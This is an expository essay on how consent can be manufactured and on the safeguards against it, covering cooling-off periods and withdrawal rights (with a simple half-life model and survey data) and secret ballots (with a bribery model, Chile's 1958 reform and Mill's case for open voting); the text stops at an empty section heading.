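# Safeguards against manufactured consent and the problem of gradual preference shaping

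## What consent requires and how it can be undone

Consent is manufactured when the party seeking it obtains it by means other than giving the person reasons they can assess. Courts, hospitals and electoral authorities have long used a few safeguards against this. A buyer gets a few days to cancel a purchase. A voter marks the ballot in a booth where nobody can watch. A lawyer with no stake in a transaction advises the person about to sign it. An adviser discloses who pays them, and a judge who owns shares in one of the parties hands the case to a colleague. Each of these is a decision-point safeguard, which means it applies to a single decision made at a particular time, such as a signature, a vote or a ruling.

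Gradual preference shaping is a change in what a person wants that happens through many small influences over months or years. No single influence is decisive, so the change can't be tied to a particular date. Parents, friends, employers and advertisers have always had this kind of influence, and much of it is harmless or good. It becomes a problem for consent when the party shaping a person's preferences also wants that person's agreement, because by the time the person signs, they really want what they are signing for. People who make decisions with the help of AI systems, some of whom consult the same system every day, now face the same problem.

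Consent matters because it changes what other people may do. Cutting into someone is normally battery, but a surgeon may do it to a patient who has agreed. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, calls this permissive consent because it releases other people from duties they would otherwise owe. Consent can also bind the person who gives it, as when someone signs a lease. People can usually withdraw a permission, but a binding agreement is meant to stop them from backing out. Both kinds of consent appear throughout the law. Levinson and Pozen (2026), in *Disconsents*, note that consent separates an enforceable contract from a loose promise, a neighbourly visit from a trespass, and lawful sex from assault.

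According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to someone else doing a particular thing under a particular description. A man who agrees to an examination for testicular cancer has agreed only to that examination. Medical consent also needs an outward sign, which can be a signature or just holding out an arm to a nurse with a needle. Safeguards mostly apply to this sign because other people can see it and record when it was given.

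### The conditions of valid consent

Consent is valid only if the person has the capacity to decide, has adequate information and agrees voluntarily. Capacity is the ability to make the decision at hand. When a patient lacks it, a proxy decides for them or their care follows an advance directive, which contains instructions they wrote earlier. Age-of-consent laws apply the same idea by setting a fixed age.

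It is harder to say what information consent requires. Courts have used several standards for what a doctor must tell a patient: what doctors conventionally mention, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what this particular patient would find relevant given her own values. None of these standards guarantees that the patient understands. Many participants in drug trials do not realise that they may receive a placebo, or that researchers run trials to gain knowledge rather than to treat them. Some philosophers hold that consent is valid if the doctor gave the patient a fair opportunity to understand. Others think that a person who did not understand a procedure has not authorised it.

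Coerced consent is not voluntary. Most philosophers define coercion roughly as a threat to leave someone seriously worse off than she is, or ought to be, if she refuses. Medical practice is stricter. If a doctor asks her own patient to join a study and he fears that his care will suffer if he declines, many would treat his consent as involuntary even though she made no threat. Bioethics practitioners also worry about undue inducement, an offer so tempting that it clouds judgment, though philosophers who have examined the idea think this happens less often than practitioners assume.

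A lack of decent alternatives is the most disputed reason for calling consent involuntary. Suppose a poor man can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky study. If his lack of alternatives makes his consent involuntary, then a rich patient whose only hope is a drug with miserable side effects cannot consent to it either, which seems absurd. One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that consent fails only when the offer itself unfairly takes options away, as a mugger's does.

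Simmons (1998), in *Consent*, adds exploitation, unfair bargaining advantage and undue influence to the list of things that make consent involuntary. He also adds a condition about what people consent to, noting that most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to commit a crime or become a slave, however freely the parties made it.

Judges mostly have to treat consent as present or absent, but its quality comes in degrees. People can be slightly or very badly misled, a little afraid or terrified. Levinson and Pozen make this point about American law, where a good deal of poor consent therefore counts as valid. The usual tests of voluntariness concern a person's options and state of mind when choosing, so someone can pass all of them after acquiring the relevant wish from the other party. The doctrine of undue influence comes closest to an exception, because courts that apply it look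 at the relationship between the parties as well as the moment of signing.

### Two ways to manufacture a yes

The phrase "manufacture of consent" goes back to the American journalist Walter Lippmann. In *Public Opinion* (1922), he wrote that the practice could be greatly refined, and that psychological research and modern communications had together changed how democracy worked. He also argued that citizens must judge distant events they cannot see, and that they do so through newspapers largely paid for by advertisers.

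Edward Bernays, who worked in public relations, recommended the practice in *The Engineering of Consent* (1947), describing it as applying scientific principles and tried methods to "getting people to support ideas and programs". He wrote that leaders of a country as large as the United States could no longer know their followers personally, and so had to master the techniques of communication. Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky later took Lippmann's phrase for the title of *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), their book on the political economy of the mass media.

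All of these writers had mass opinion in mind, but the definition at the start of this section also fits a single person consenting to a single agreement. At that scale, someone can get consent in two quite different ways, by pressuring the person into acting against what they want or by changing what they want.

Suppose a roofing salesman sits in a retired woman's kitchen for three hours. He tells her that the price expires at midnight and ignores two requests to leave, and she eventually signs. She did not want a new roof when he arrived and still does not want one. She signed to get him out of the house, and anyone who asks her the next morning will find that out.

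Now suppose he never mentions a contract. He calls every other week for a year, brings cake and asks after her grandchildren. He talks about storms and about neighbours who neglect their houses. She gradually comes to see a new roof as a sign that a person is still coping, and in the spring she rings him to order one. If her daughter asks about it the next morning, she will truthfully say that she has wanted it for months.

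If the old roof leaked and he showed her the damp in the loft, he gave her a reason she could check with another roofer, and he changed her mind by ordinary persuasion. Real cases often mix such reasons with other kinds of influence, so the boundary is not always clear. She might have agreed partly because of the damp but largely because of the cake.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew draws a similar contrast in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association. A guest who gets an ornament from his host by threatening violence has no right to take it home. In a second case, the host offers the ornament freely because his family punished him throughout childhood whenever he sought anything for himself, and he now sincerely prefers that other people have what they like. Pettigrew thinks the guest still does wrong by accepting, though less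 wrong than if he had used threats. His reason is how the host's preference formed and how little room that process left the host to make up his own mind.

This is an intuition about cases, and a reader who thinks sincerity is enough to make a gift valid may not share it. Also, unlike the roofer, Pettigrew's guest did nothing to shape his host. A family or society can spoil someone's consent even when the person who benefits did not manufacture it.

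### Void and voidable agreements

The legal effect of defective consent depends on the defect. A void act never had legal effect, whatever the parties believed, while a voidable act has legal effect until someone entitled to do so has it set aside. In common-law countries, a contract signed because of a threat, misrepresentation or undue influence is usually voidable. If someone seizes another person's hand and uses it to sign, the contract is void.

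The distinction between void and voidable matters most when a third person acquires the property. Suppose a woman sells a painting to a dealer who has lied to her about it, and the dealer resells it to a collector who doesn't know about the lie. If her sale was void, she still owns the painting and can generally claim it from the collector. If the sale was only voidable and she had not set it aside before the resale, the dealer could pass ownership to the collector. The collector then keeps the painting, and she has to pursue the dealer for money.

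A court may also refuse to set a voidable contract aside if the person who signed it learned the truth and carried on as before, or waited too long. She therefore has to notice the defect, want to undo the agreement and act in time. The woman who signed to get the salesman out of her kitchen may well do all of this, but the woman who rang him in the spring has no wish to undo the agreement.

Setting aside a transaction works for money and property, because a court can order a refund but cannot reverse an operation. When a permission is ongoing, the practical remedy is to withdraw it, which affects only what happens afterward. A participant can leave a clinical trial at any point. The European Union's data protection regulation lets people withdraw consent to the processing of their data at any time, without having to show that the consent was flawed.

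### Preventing, exposing and undoing pressure

Secret ballots and recusal prevent pressure from influencing a decision. A voter who cannot prove how she voted is a poor target for a bribe, because the briber cannot check her vote. Recusal, in which a decision-maker withdraws because of an interest in the outcome or an appearance of bias, protects other people from a ruling by someone with a reason to favour one side.

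Disclosure of interests and independent advice expose the pressure on a client without removing it, and leave the decision to her. She may learn that the broker earns a commission on the product he is praising, or hear from a lawyer acting only for her what a guarantee could cost her.

Cooling-off periods let people undo a transaction within a fixed time without giving a reason. A court can also set a transaction aside, but the person must prove a ground such as undue influence.

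Only withdrawal and setting aside act after a person has signed or voted. The other safeguards act mainly before or during that step, and nobody can find a secret ballot to correct it once it is in the box. The groups do overlap a little. A judge deciding whether to set a gift aside will often want to know whether the giver had independent advice, so a safeguard that exposes pressure can later help someone undo the gift or defend it.

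### More reliance on consent and less trust in it

Much now depends on these safeguards. Levinson and Pozen argue that over the past fifty years American law has relied increasingly on consent while confidence in consent has fallen. From the 1970s, legislators and regulators moved away from mandates and prohibitions towards rules that let people agree to things, and they relied on disclosure to address doubts about the quality of the agreement. The "I Agree" box is the most obvious result. Consent is also used to justify arbitration clauses in employment contracts, police searches and plea bargains. Chief Justice Warren Burger explained in 1970 that the criminal courts could function on their existing resources only if at least 90% of defendants pleaded guilty. Institutions that need so many people to agree come under pressure to accept poor-quality consent.

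Levinson and Pozen add that, over the same decades, scholars and activists drew attention to inequalities that leave many people little power to refuse. Behavioural economists documented the errors people make when choosing, and firms used these findings to design their sales. Political polarisation made collective agreement harder to reach and less convincing when reached.

The evidence that confidence in consent has fallen is weaker than the evidence that reliance on it has grown. Levinson and Pozen know of no data on how public attitudes to consent have changed over time, so they argue from complaints across many fields of law and from charts of how often books mention "structural inequality" and "behavioral economics". They do not claim that consent was better in the past, and they point out that under coverture the law presumed that a woman who married had agreed to merge her legal identity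 into her husband's.

Levinson and Pozen sort the possible responses into four kinds. Lawmakers can lower the standard for valid consent, replace consent with direct regulation, strengthen the rules that protect it, or change the background conditions that make it poor. Most of the safeguards described above are protective rules, and Levinson and Pozen are not hopeful about those. They write that disclosure requirements often give people too little information, too much, or the wrong kind. They would rather change the background conditions, for instance by curbing the market power of technology firms or strengthening unions. They admit that this approach also compromises consent, since a union that bargains for everyone overrides the workers who would prefer not to pay for it.

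Privacy lawyers disagree about whether the law should keep relying on consent. Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, would keep it but require evidence that people understood what they agreed to, using tests like those in online workplace training. They report that their preliminary experiments suggest this is feasible. Bougiakiotis (2026), in *The Case for Abolishing Consent in Data Privacy Law*, rejects the assumptions that better decision-makers would produce the right level of privacy and that a decision to share data mainly concerns the person who shares it. If he is right, even a perfect comprehension test would leave much of the problem unsolved.

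Better comprehension would not help the woman who rang the roofer either, since she may already understand the contract fully. In the late twentieth century, critical legal scholars raised a related difficulty, arguing that people's preferences can be manipulated and adapt to circumstances they did not choose. Levinson and Pozen report that lawmakers mostly dismissed such radical critiques. This does not surprise them, because they doubt that a capitalist democracy could answer the critiques fully without giving up liberalism.

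## Cooling-off periods and rights of withdrawal

Cooling-off periods suit buyers who sign under pressure, such as a woman who agrees to buy a new roof to get the salesman out of her kitchen. She can cancel before the deadline without proving anything.

### From the pitch to the deadline

Lawmakers first designed cooling-off periods for doorstep sales. The seller chooses the time and place, and the buyer can't end the pitch by walking out, so she has to ask the seller to leave, which many people find hard. She also sees only one product and has no competing prices to compare. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) reprints part of a script that a company used to sell cameras in the 1960s. The salesman quoted $9.97 a year, then said that other customers disliked dragging out such a small debt and asked whether the family could pay the same sum every month instead. By the end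 of the visit, the charge had gone from under $10 a year to about $150 over fifteen months.

Once the buyer has signed, the seller must tell her, usually in writing, that she may cancel. The waiting period lets her do things that were difficult during the visit, such as reading the contract, looking up other prices and asking her daughter's opinion. If she sends a cancellation before the deadline, the contract ends and she gets her money back, sometimes minus a small fee. If she does nothing, the contract binds her. The law therefore treats her silence as a decision to keep the goods, even if she never read the notice or kept putting off the cancellation letter.

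### The main rules

Britain introduced a cooling-off period in its Hire Purchase Act of 1964. The committee that proposed it described the buyers it had in mind as "usually ignorant and credulous", and admitted that letting one party cancel a bargain was "novel and not inherently attractive". Michigan introduced one in 1965. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, then wrote a national rule for door-to-door sales, which took effect in 1974 and gives buyers three business days to cancel.

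The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 had already given borrowers three business days to cancel many loans secured on their homes. The House of Representatives had passed a bill that would instead have made lenders disclose the terms of the loan three days before the borrower signed. The committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills moved the three days to after the signature and gave no reason.

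The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 gives consumers fourteen days to withdraw from most distance contracts, such as online purchases, and from most contracts made away from a trader's premises. For goods, the fourteen days generally run from delivery. A 2023 amendment requires traders who sell through a website or app to offer a clearly labelled withdrawal function there from 19 June 2026. A buyer can then withdraw in a few clicks instead of writing a letter, but the contract still stands if she does nothing.

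Other countries have chosen different lengths. WEstjustice's *Knock it off!* (2017), a report by Australian community lawyers on door-to-door selling, lists ten business days in Australia for sales the buyer did not solicit, ten days in Canada and five in Singapore. Sovern, interviewed for Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind*, called the choice of three days somewhat arbitrary. A better choice would be based on how quickly the effect of a sales pitch wears off.

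### What a waiting period can correct

Rights of withdrawal raise prices in a competitive market, so all buyers pay for returned goods, including those who never send anything back. Eidenmüller, in *Why Withdrawal Rights?* (2011), cites research in which 10% of customers accounted for 40% of withdrawals. Retailers also told German researchers that some customers "borrowed" wedding dresses for the day. Eidenmüller argues that lawmakers should grant the right only where its benefits clearly exceed these costs. When the problem is a distorted choice, he looks for situations in which buyers' judgment is typically badly distorted when they sign and normally recovers before the withdrawal period ends.

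Eidenmüller separates distortions caused by outside pressure from those caused by the buyer's own biases. Surprise, time pressure and a salesman who will not leave are outside pressures, and they mostly end when the salesman goes. Eidenmüller therefore supports a compulsory right of withdrawal for doorstep sales. If buyers could waive the right, a salesman could pressure them into waiving it, just as he could pressure them into signing.

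A buyer's own biases persist after the salesman leaves. She may be too optimistic, give too little weight to distant costs, or stick with her existing arrangement. These biases are more dangerous when contracts are complicated. Eidenmüller sees no reason to think that people understand a timeshare or a life insurance policy better a week after signing than they did before. He still supports withdrawal rights for such contracts because a mistake can be financially ruinous, sellers often apply pressure, and a pause lets buyers ask for advice.

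Online shopping raises a different problem, since a person ordering shoes may be calm but not know whether they will fit until she tries them on. Eidenmüller would let her choose between a slightly more expensive contract with a right of withdrawal and a cheaper one without it, whereas EU law gives her the right whether or not she wants to pay for it. For services such as legal advice, whose quality a layperson cannot judge even afterwards, he thinks a waiting period normally helps very little.

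### Half-lives and deadlines

Eidenmüller offers no formula, but a simple model makes his condition for distorted choices more precise. Let v be the buyer's settled valuation of the goods, meaning what they are worth to her once the pitch has worn off. Let d be the boost that the pitch gives to this valuation, and let h be the half-life of the boost, the number of days in which half of it fades. After t days she values the goods at

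v + d × 2^(−t/h)

When the period ends, she withdraws if this figure is below the price. We assume for now that she remembers to cancel and that doing so costs her nothing.

In an illustrative case with invented numbers, a salesman sells a woman a set of kitchen knives for $60. They are worth $20 to her, but his pitch adds $60 to her valuation, so she values them at $80 when she signs. This increase halves every two days. Her valuation falls below the price after about 1.2 days, when 60 × 2^(−t/2) drops below 40, with t in days. By the end of a three-day cooling-off period, she values the knives at about $41 and sends them back.

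If p is the price, the time at which she changes her mind is

h × log₂(d / (p − v))

provided that the price lies above her settled valuation and below what she was willing to pay when she signed. Doubling the size of the boost delays this moment by exactly one half-life, or two days here. Doubling the half-life doubles the delay itself. To keep the knives sold beyond a three-day deadline, the salesman would have to raise the boost from $60 to about $113, or make the original boost fade with a half-life of a little over five days. A fourteen-day period would work against half-lives of up to about 24 days in this example, but a boost that lasts for many months would outlive both deadlines.

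The woman who signed to end the roofer's visit fits the model even better, because her reason for signing disappeared when he drove away. In her case h is a matter of minutes, so a deadline the next morning would be late enough. She may still not cancel, and most of the evidence concerns whether buyers do.

### How often buyers withdraw

In one of two 1981 surveys of the door-to-door rule for the FTC, the Public Sector Research Group questioned more than 1,400 consumers, and none reported using the rule to cancel a purchase. This result counts less against the rule than it seems to, because Sovern's account of the survey shows that few respondents had reason to cancel in time. Only some had bought anything the rule covered: 16.4% had bought from a door-to-door seller in the previous year, 31.4% at a "product party" and 12.4% from someone selling at their workplace. Sovern counts 28 buyers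 who were less than very satisfied. Only seven were unhappy before the product arrived, and for about four in five buyers it arrived after the three-day cancellation period had ended.

Almost all of the less satisfied buyers did nothing. When asked why, 63% said they were not that dissatisfied, 27% said they had not wanted to offend the salesperson, and 27% thought that acting would do no good. The group was small, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that some of the embarrassment of the original visit can last after the salesperson leaves.

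Walker Research surveyed 112 executives of direct-selling companies for the FTC's other study. The 100 who gave estimates put cancellations within three days at 0.3% of all contracts. About a third either did not know whether their company had any cancellations or said distributors handled them, so the true figure may well have been higher. Among companies that reported cancellations, the average rate was 6%.

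Sovern's own 2010 survey also relied on sellers' reports. His assistants called 1,875 businesses and got answers from 200, mostly home improvement contractors and some gyms. Of the 155 that gave customers a notice of the right to cancel, 35% said buyers never cancelled within three days and another 29% put the rate below 1%. None sold only door to door, and the businesses willing to answer may have been more honest than those that hung up, so their customers may have had less reason to cancel.

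Among sellers who gave only a written notice of the right to cancel, 53% said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told buyers in person. Many people do not read what they sign, and hearing a seller mention the right may also make using it seem acceptable. One seller who did not mention it said that doing so might "induce a cancellation". However, Sovern did not randomly assign sellers to tell buyers in person, and those who did may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they tracked cancellations. Even among these sellers, 57% reported that fewer than 1% of buyers, if any, cancelled.

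Eidenmüller puts European withdrawal rates at 2–5% for doorstep sales and 15–35% for distance sales. The doorstep range is approximate, since the studies he cites give 1.8% for a voluntary right in Germany and around 6% in a British survey, but the gap is still too large to dismiss. Someone who orders two sizes of the same shoe expects to return one, and has both before the deadline. Someone who orders a vacuum cleaner on the doorstep may still be waiting for it when the deadline passes. A buyer is sure to see the goods before the deadline if she has fourteen days from delivery, but not if she has three days from signature.

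The best evidence that people use these rights comes from Australia. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) used telephone interviews with 1,500 consumers to estimate that about 8% had exercised a cooling-off right in the previous two years. Many of them had done so just after signing or just before the deadline. The estimate is a share of people rather than of contracts, so it cannot be compared with the American and European rates, but it is evidence against the claim that hardly anyone uses the right.

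### Could few withdrawals mean better selling?

A right of withdrawal can deter bad behaviour even if few people use it. If sellers expect tricked customers to cancel, they may stop tricking them, and their customers will then have little reason to withdraw. Sovern accepts this possibility in the Marketplace interview. Eidenmüller also suggests that the withdrawal rate for doorstep sales may be low partly because most buyers were right to make their contracts. The 1981 consumer survey gives the idea some support, since few of the buyers surveyed were unhappy.

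Before the FTC adopted its rule, several officials similarly told it that complaints about door-to-door selling had dropped sharply after their states introduced cooling-off periods. Complaints can fall for many reasons, though, and other testimony cast doubt on the laws' effect. Michigan already had a cooling-off law when its Consumer Council received 68 complaints about door-to-door sales in a year. Only seven of those complaints involved a buyer who had asked to cancel within three business days.

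The deterrence argument depends on sellers expecting badly treated buyers to cancel. Yet most of Michigan's complainants, who had reason to cancel, had not done so. Sellers' reports on costs also fit poorly with a large change in their conduct. More than four-fifths of those who answered Sovern's question said that the right to cancel had cost them nothing or very little. Honest firms that never needed to change could have said this truthfully, and many firms had allowed cancellations before the rule existed. The answers are harder to reconcile with the idea that the rule forced aggressive sellers to give up profitable methods.

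Sellers who told buyers about their right to withdraw in speech reported more cancellations than those who gave written notice. If nearly everyone who kept a contract was content with it, the form of notice should make little difference, so this suggests that some of the other sellers' customers would have withdrawn had they known they could. The survey cannot establish this because sellers chose their own practice, but a trial that randomly varied the notice could. On current evidence, better selling is probably part of the reason buyers don't cancel, but it is unlikely to be the whole reason.

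### Why buyers stay silent

People tend to value things more once they own them, which economists call the endowment effect. In one experiment, Jack Knetsch gave people either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and about nine in ten of each group refused to swap. Other researchers found that merely holding a coupon for a restaurant made people like that restaurant more, so a buyer may grow attached to an order before it arrives. She may also look for reasons why the purchase was sensible, to avoid admitting a mistake. Psychologists call this reducing cognitive dissonance.

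In the knife example, the buyer values the set at about $41 when the three days end, which is $19 below the price. She will keep it if owning it has added more than $19 to its value for her, or if writing to the seller seems like $19 worth of trouble. The effect of the pitch may have largely worn off by then, but a little attachment or effort is enough to keep her from returning the set.

Eidenmüller treats these two kinds of attachment differently. He would disregard the endowment effect when making policy, because a person's valuation before she owned a thing is no more correct than her valuation afterwards. He worries more about biased attention to the good points of a purchase, since it can keep someone in a contract that is plainly bad for her. The distinction is hard to apply when a buyer says she has come to like her knives, because she may be reporting a new preference or defending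 a mistake, and she may not know which.

Sellers can take advantage of all this. Hoeppner (2012) argues in *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* that a cooling-off period rewards sellers for securing compliance that lasts beyond the deadline. A buyer who merely gives in will cancel, so the seller benefits from making her feel committed. The psychologist Robert Cialdini reported that some sales organisations responded to cooling-off rules by having customers fill in the agreement themselves. People like to act consistently with what they have written in their own hand, so this tactic lengthens h in the formula.

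The right to cancel can even help to close the sale. The campaign group Consumer Action says in *Cooling off doesn't work* that sales staff use it as "false reassurance" that signing commits the buyer to nothing, knowing that very few will cancel. Research makes this complaint somewhat plausible, because people underestimate how attached they will become to a thing and how likely they are to let a deadline pass. Hoeppner predicts that the overall result is too many doorstep contracts and too few cancellations. His argument is theoretical, based on earlier experiments about commitment and returning favours, and does not show how large the effect is in actual sales.

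### Letting the contract lapse

Hoeppner proposes reversing the default, so that the contract would lapse at the end of the period unless the buyer confirmed it. He compares this to German law on minors, whose contracts generally need a legal representative's consent. Under his proposal, the buyer would act as her own representative a few days later. In 1970 the National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy organisation, had already published a model law under which a buyer would owe nothing on a sale made outside the seller's premises until she affirmed it in writing.

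Eidenmüller once proposed such a confirmation rule himself, and in *Why Withdrawal Rights?* he explains why he changed his mind. Most buyers would confirm, so the rule would add a step to many sound contracts to stop a few bad ones. It would also tempt people to order goods, use them for a week and let the contract lapse. Finally, it would make no sense for online buyers who had deliberately paid for a right of withdrawal, since they already know they have it.

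The temptation to borrow goods is a problem only if the seller delivers before the buyer confirms. A seller of roofs or solar panels can wait two days before starting work. The cost of the extra step is harder to avoid, but it should be small compared with the price of a roof. Eidenmüller's objections are therefore stronger for cheap goods that people want at once than for the large doorstep contracts that cause the most harm.

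Australian researchers tried to compare the two defaults. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* describes an online survey of 759 consumers that he ran with Josh Newton of Deakin University. Participants made an initial choice and could later switch to an alternative. *New research shows cooling off doesn't work* (2016), published by Consumer Action, which commissioned the work, gives the main results. Nobody made contact when they had to do so to change their minds, as under a cooling-off rule, or to opt in. When the seller contacted them and asked whether they wanted to opt in, 30% switched.

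Harrison and Consumer Action take this as support for a confirmation rule. Harrison proposes that a contract signed at home should lapse unless the buyer contacts the company between 24 and 48 hours later, and that the seller may not approach her in the meantime. The experiment shows that inertia is powerful, but under this rule inertia would also end contracts that people wanted. The WEstjustice report acknowledges the objection that opting in might be "too effective" and proposes a trial among sellers of solar panels, where its lawyers had seen much of the harm. The experiment's published results are a weak basis for predicting how many real buyers would confirm, because they give no group sizes and come from an online survey in which people faced no salesman and risked none of their own money.

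In the experiment, people reconsidered only when prompted, and the prompt came from the seller, whom Harrison would keep away. A neutral reminder shortly before the deadline might avoid this conflict, and it would fit Sovern's finding that buyers cancel more often when someone tells them they can. Neither of them tested a reminder from anyone other than the seller.

Another option is to put the delay before the commitment, as the House of Representatives wanted for home loans in 1968. Australia did this for vocational students in 2016, after aggressive selling of courses wasted large amounts of public money. Colleges may not accept a student's loan request until two business days after enrolment. Consumer Affairs Victoria found that hardly anyone uses the cooling-off period for a retirement village or a building project, because these contracts take a long time to arrange and people who have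 doubts pull out before they sign.

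## Secret ballots

A secret ballot has to protect a voter while she votes, because she can't cancel her vote afterwards. It works against both threats and bribes, because whoever threatens or bribes her can't check how she voted.

The usual modern form of secret ballot is the Australian ballot, which Australia first used in 1856. The government prints one paper that lists all the options, and the voter marks it alone. Secrecy has to be compulsory, for the same reason that Eidenmüller would not let doorstep buyers waive their right to withdraw. If voters could choose to vote openly, a vote buyer would pay only those who did, and a landlord would suspect anyone who voted in secret.

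### The price of a vote that nobody can check

Suppose a man offers a voter a bribe b to support his candidate. Voting against her own preference costs her c, which includes any discomfort she feels about it. The buyer has a chance q of finding out how she voted, and he pays unless he discovers that she broke the bargain. If she keeps it, she gains b − c. If she agrees and then votes as she likes, she gets the money only when he fails to find out, which is worth (1 − q) × b on average. She does better by selling her vote when b − c is greater than (1 − q) × b, which simplifies to

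q × b > c

The condition is the same if he pays only after confirming her vote, because she then expects to receive q × b for a vote that costs her c.

Suppose a buyer offers a voter 30 to vote against her preference, which costs her 10, and she loses the bribe if he finds out she broke the bargain. Keeping the bargain is worth 20 to her. Breaking it is worth 30(1 − q) on average, where q is the chance he finds out. In an open vote, q is 1, so breaking the bargain gains her nothing. Breaking it is worth 15 when q is one half and 20, the same as keeping it, when q is one third. If q falls to 0.3, she expects 21 from breaking the bargain, so she takes the money and votes as she pleases. A buyer who understands this won't offer the bribe.

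He could offer more, but the bribe has to exceed c divided by q, which is 100 when q is 0.1 and 1,000 when q is 0.01. If q is zero, no bribe is large enough. The model leaves out voters who feel bound to keep a promise once they have taken the money, and they may deliver their votes even in perfect secrecy.

The same arithmetic applies to threats, with b as the harm the voter would suffer for disobeying. That harm can be much larger than a bribe, and a landlord pays nothing when his tenant obeys. If eviction would cost the tenant 1,000, a one-in-fifty chance of discovery is enough to outweigh a cost of 10. Tenants act on the chance they perceive, so a landlord who can't check how they voted still has power over those who think he can.

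### Chile's ballot reform of 1958

In an essay published in 1824, after his death, the economist David Ricardo wrote of such a tenant: "It is not he who has the vote, really and substantially, but his landlord." In *Land and Power*, Baland and Robinson (2006) studied what happened when Chilean landowners lost this power more than a century later.

Before 1958, each Chilean party printed its own ballot papers, and a man who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist one. Large landowners taught their workers to sign their names, because only literate people could register, and went with them to vote. They had the most control over the *inquilinos*, permanent workers who lived on the estates. Most of these families thought they were better off there than outside, and the owner could expel them.

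Baland and Robinson use this to explain why parties bought votes from landowners instead of from individual voters. A landowner who can't observe how hard his workers try may pay them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they fear losing their jobs. He can then use the same fear to direct their votes at little extra cost. In the model, this is worthwhile for him if the workers value the job's total advantage over the alternatives, added up over time, more than voting for their own party.

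A law of 31 May 1958 introduced a single official ballot paper. Baland and Robinson compared the right-wing share of the vote in 246 municipalities at the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965. They used agricultural censuses to estimate the ratio of inquilinos to registered voters in each municipality.

| Municipalities | Right-wing vote, 1957 | Right-wing vote, 1965 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
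| Fewer inquilinos than the median | 32.1% | 15.9% | −16.2 points |
| More inquilinos than the median | 49.1% | 18.8% | −30.3 points |
| Gap | 17.0 points | 2.9 points | −14.1 points |

The right lost votes everywhere, and secrecy cannot be the whole reason, since the centrist Christian Democrats were growing quickly and won the presidency in 1964. The evidence that secrecy mattered is the additional fall of 14.1 points in places with more inquilinos. Regressions that allow for lasting differences between municipalities give a similar result. In 1957, an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio of inquilinos to voters was associated with a vote share for the right that was 6.1 percentage points higher. By 1965, Baland and Robinson could no longer detect a link.

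The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The number of registered voters grew between the elections, and there are no records of how many of the new ones were inquilinos. Baland and Robinson therefore tried six sets of assumptions about registration. The estimated effect always had the expected sign, but it sometimes lost statistical significance, especially when they let each province follow its own trend. The estimate was also smaller and less consistent in 1961. Baland and Robinson reasonably expected the reform to take time to work, but a slow change leaves more room for other causes, such as the Christian Democrats' appeal to rural voters.

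Land prices offer a separate test. If an owner can sell his workers' votes, the price of his estate should include their value, and a secret ballot should lower that price. Bellemare's *Land and Politics* quotes a follow-up study which found that the reform reduced land prices by about 26% where these ties between landowners and workers predominated. Prices may also have fallen because buyers feared that a left-wing government would redistribute land. The reform would have partly caused that fear too, since landowners could no longer deliver the votes that kept the left out.

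### Mill's case for open voting

John Stuart Mill opposed the secret ballot even though he knew about the power of landlords. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that a vote is a trust because it gives a person power over others, so a voter, like a juror, has a duty to choose what he thinks best for the public, whatever his private wishes. Mill thought secrecy would encourage people to treat the vote as their own property and use it for gain or spite. If they had to vote in front of their neighbours, they would at least need reasons they could defend.

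Mill accepted that secrecy was the lesser evil where a powerful few could coerce the many. He believed this threat had faded in Britain over the previous thirty years, and that the voter's own selfishness had become the greater danger. Parliament still introduced the secret ballot in 1872. Chile's experience suggests that coercion can last a long time where one man controls both jobs and houses.

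In practice, open voting makes people answerable to whoever can reward or punish them, rather than to the public. An inquilino had far more to fear from the landowner than from his neighbours' opinion of his reasons. Mill is right that a secret voter never has to justify her choice, but she can still explain it honestly to her friends, and she can lie about it to her boss. *Is There a Secret Ballot?* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2013) reports a national survey of Americans in which over 70% said they told other people how they voted.

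### Where secrecy leaks

In the same survey, 25% of respondents did not believe that their choices stayed secret. Gerber and colleagues found that social forces seemed to influence these respondents' votes more than other people's. This fits the model, in which voters act on how likely they think discovery is. But it is only a correlation, and people who distrust the ballot may differ from others in ways that also make them easier to influence.

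Dowling, Doherty and colleagues (2019), in *The voting experience and beliefs about ballot secrecy*, found that many Americans think someone could match a ballot to their name or watch them fill it in. Such doubts can keep people from voting. *Do Perceptions of Ballot Secrecy Influence Turnout?* reports a field experiment that sent registered voters letters about secrecy protections before the 2010 general election. The letters raised turnout among people with no record of voting but had no apparent effect on those who had voted before. Because it was an experiment, it is better evidence than the survey that beliefs about secrecy change what people do, although it measured turnout and not choice of candidate.

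Even when the ballot is perfectly secret, it is easy to find out who voted. A party can therefore pay its own lukewarm supporters to turn out, or pay its opponents to stay at home. Keeping an opponent at home improves the party's margin by one vote instead of the two it would gain if she switched, but the party can check that she didn't vote. Gary Cox and Morgan Kousser studied newspaper reports from rural New York and found that payments for staying at home became more common after the state adopted the secret ballot in 1890. Under English law, both kinds of payment are bribery.

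Postal voting removes the privacy of the booth. A voter can mark her paper at the kitchen table while her husband or a party worker watches, which raises q to 1. Fraudsters can also bypass her choice. The Election Court's judgment in *Erlam & Ors v Rahman & Anor* (2015), a case about a London mayoral election, describes how someone may persuade a voter to hand over her signed statement with a blank ballot paper and then fill in the paper himself. In an earlier case from Birmingham, false votes made up nearly half of those recorded for the winning candidates. Postal voting also helps people who are ill or away from home, so governments that offer it give up some secrecy to make voting easier.

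A voter can also defeat the secrecy of the booth by photographing her marked ballot and sending the picture to a buyer. The picture is imperfect proof because she may be able to ask for a fresh ballot afterward and vote differently. New Hampshire banned such photographs, but a federal appeals court struck down the ban in 2016, partly because the state could not point to any vote-buying that had involved them. The lack of cases is a fair reason to doubt that the problem was common there, but it is weaker evidence about places where vote-buying is common and buyers would know how to use a photograph.

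### Why voters get no receipt

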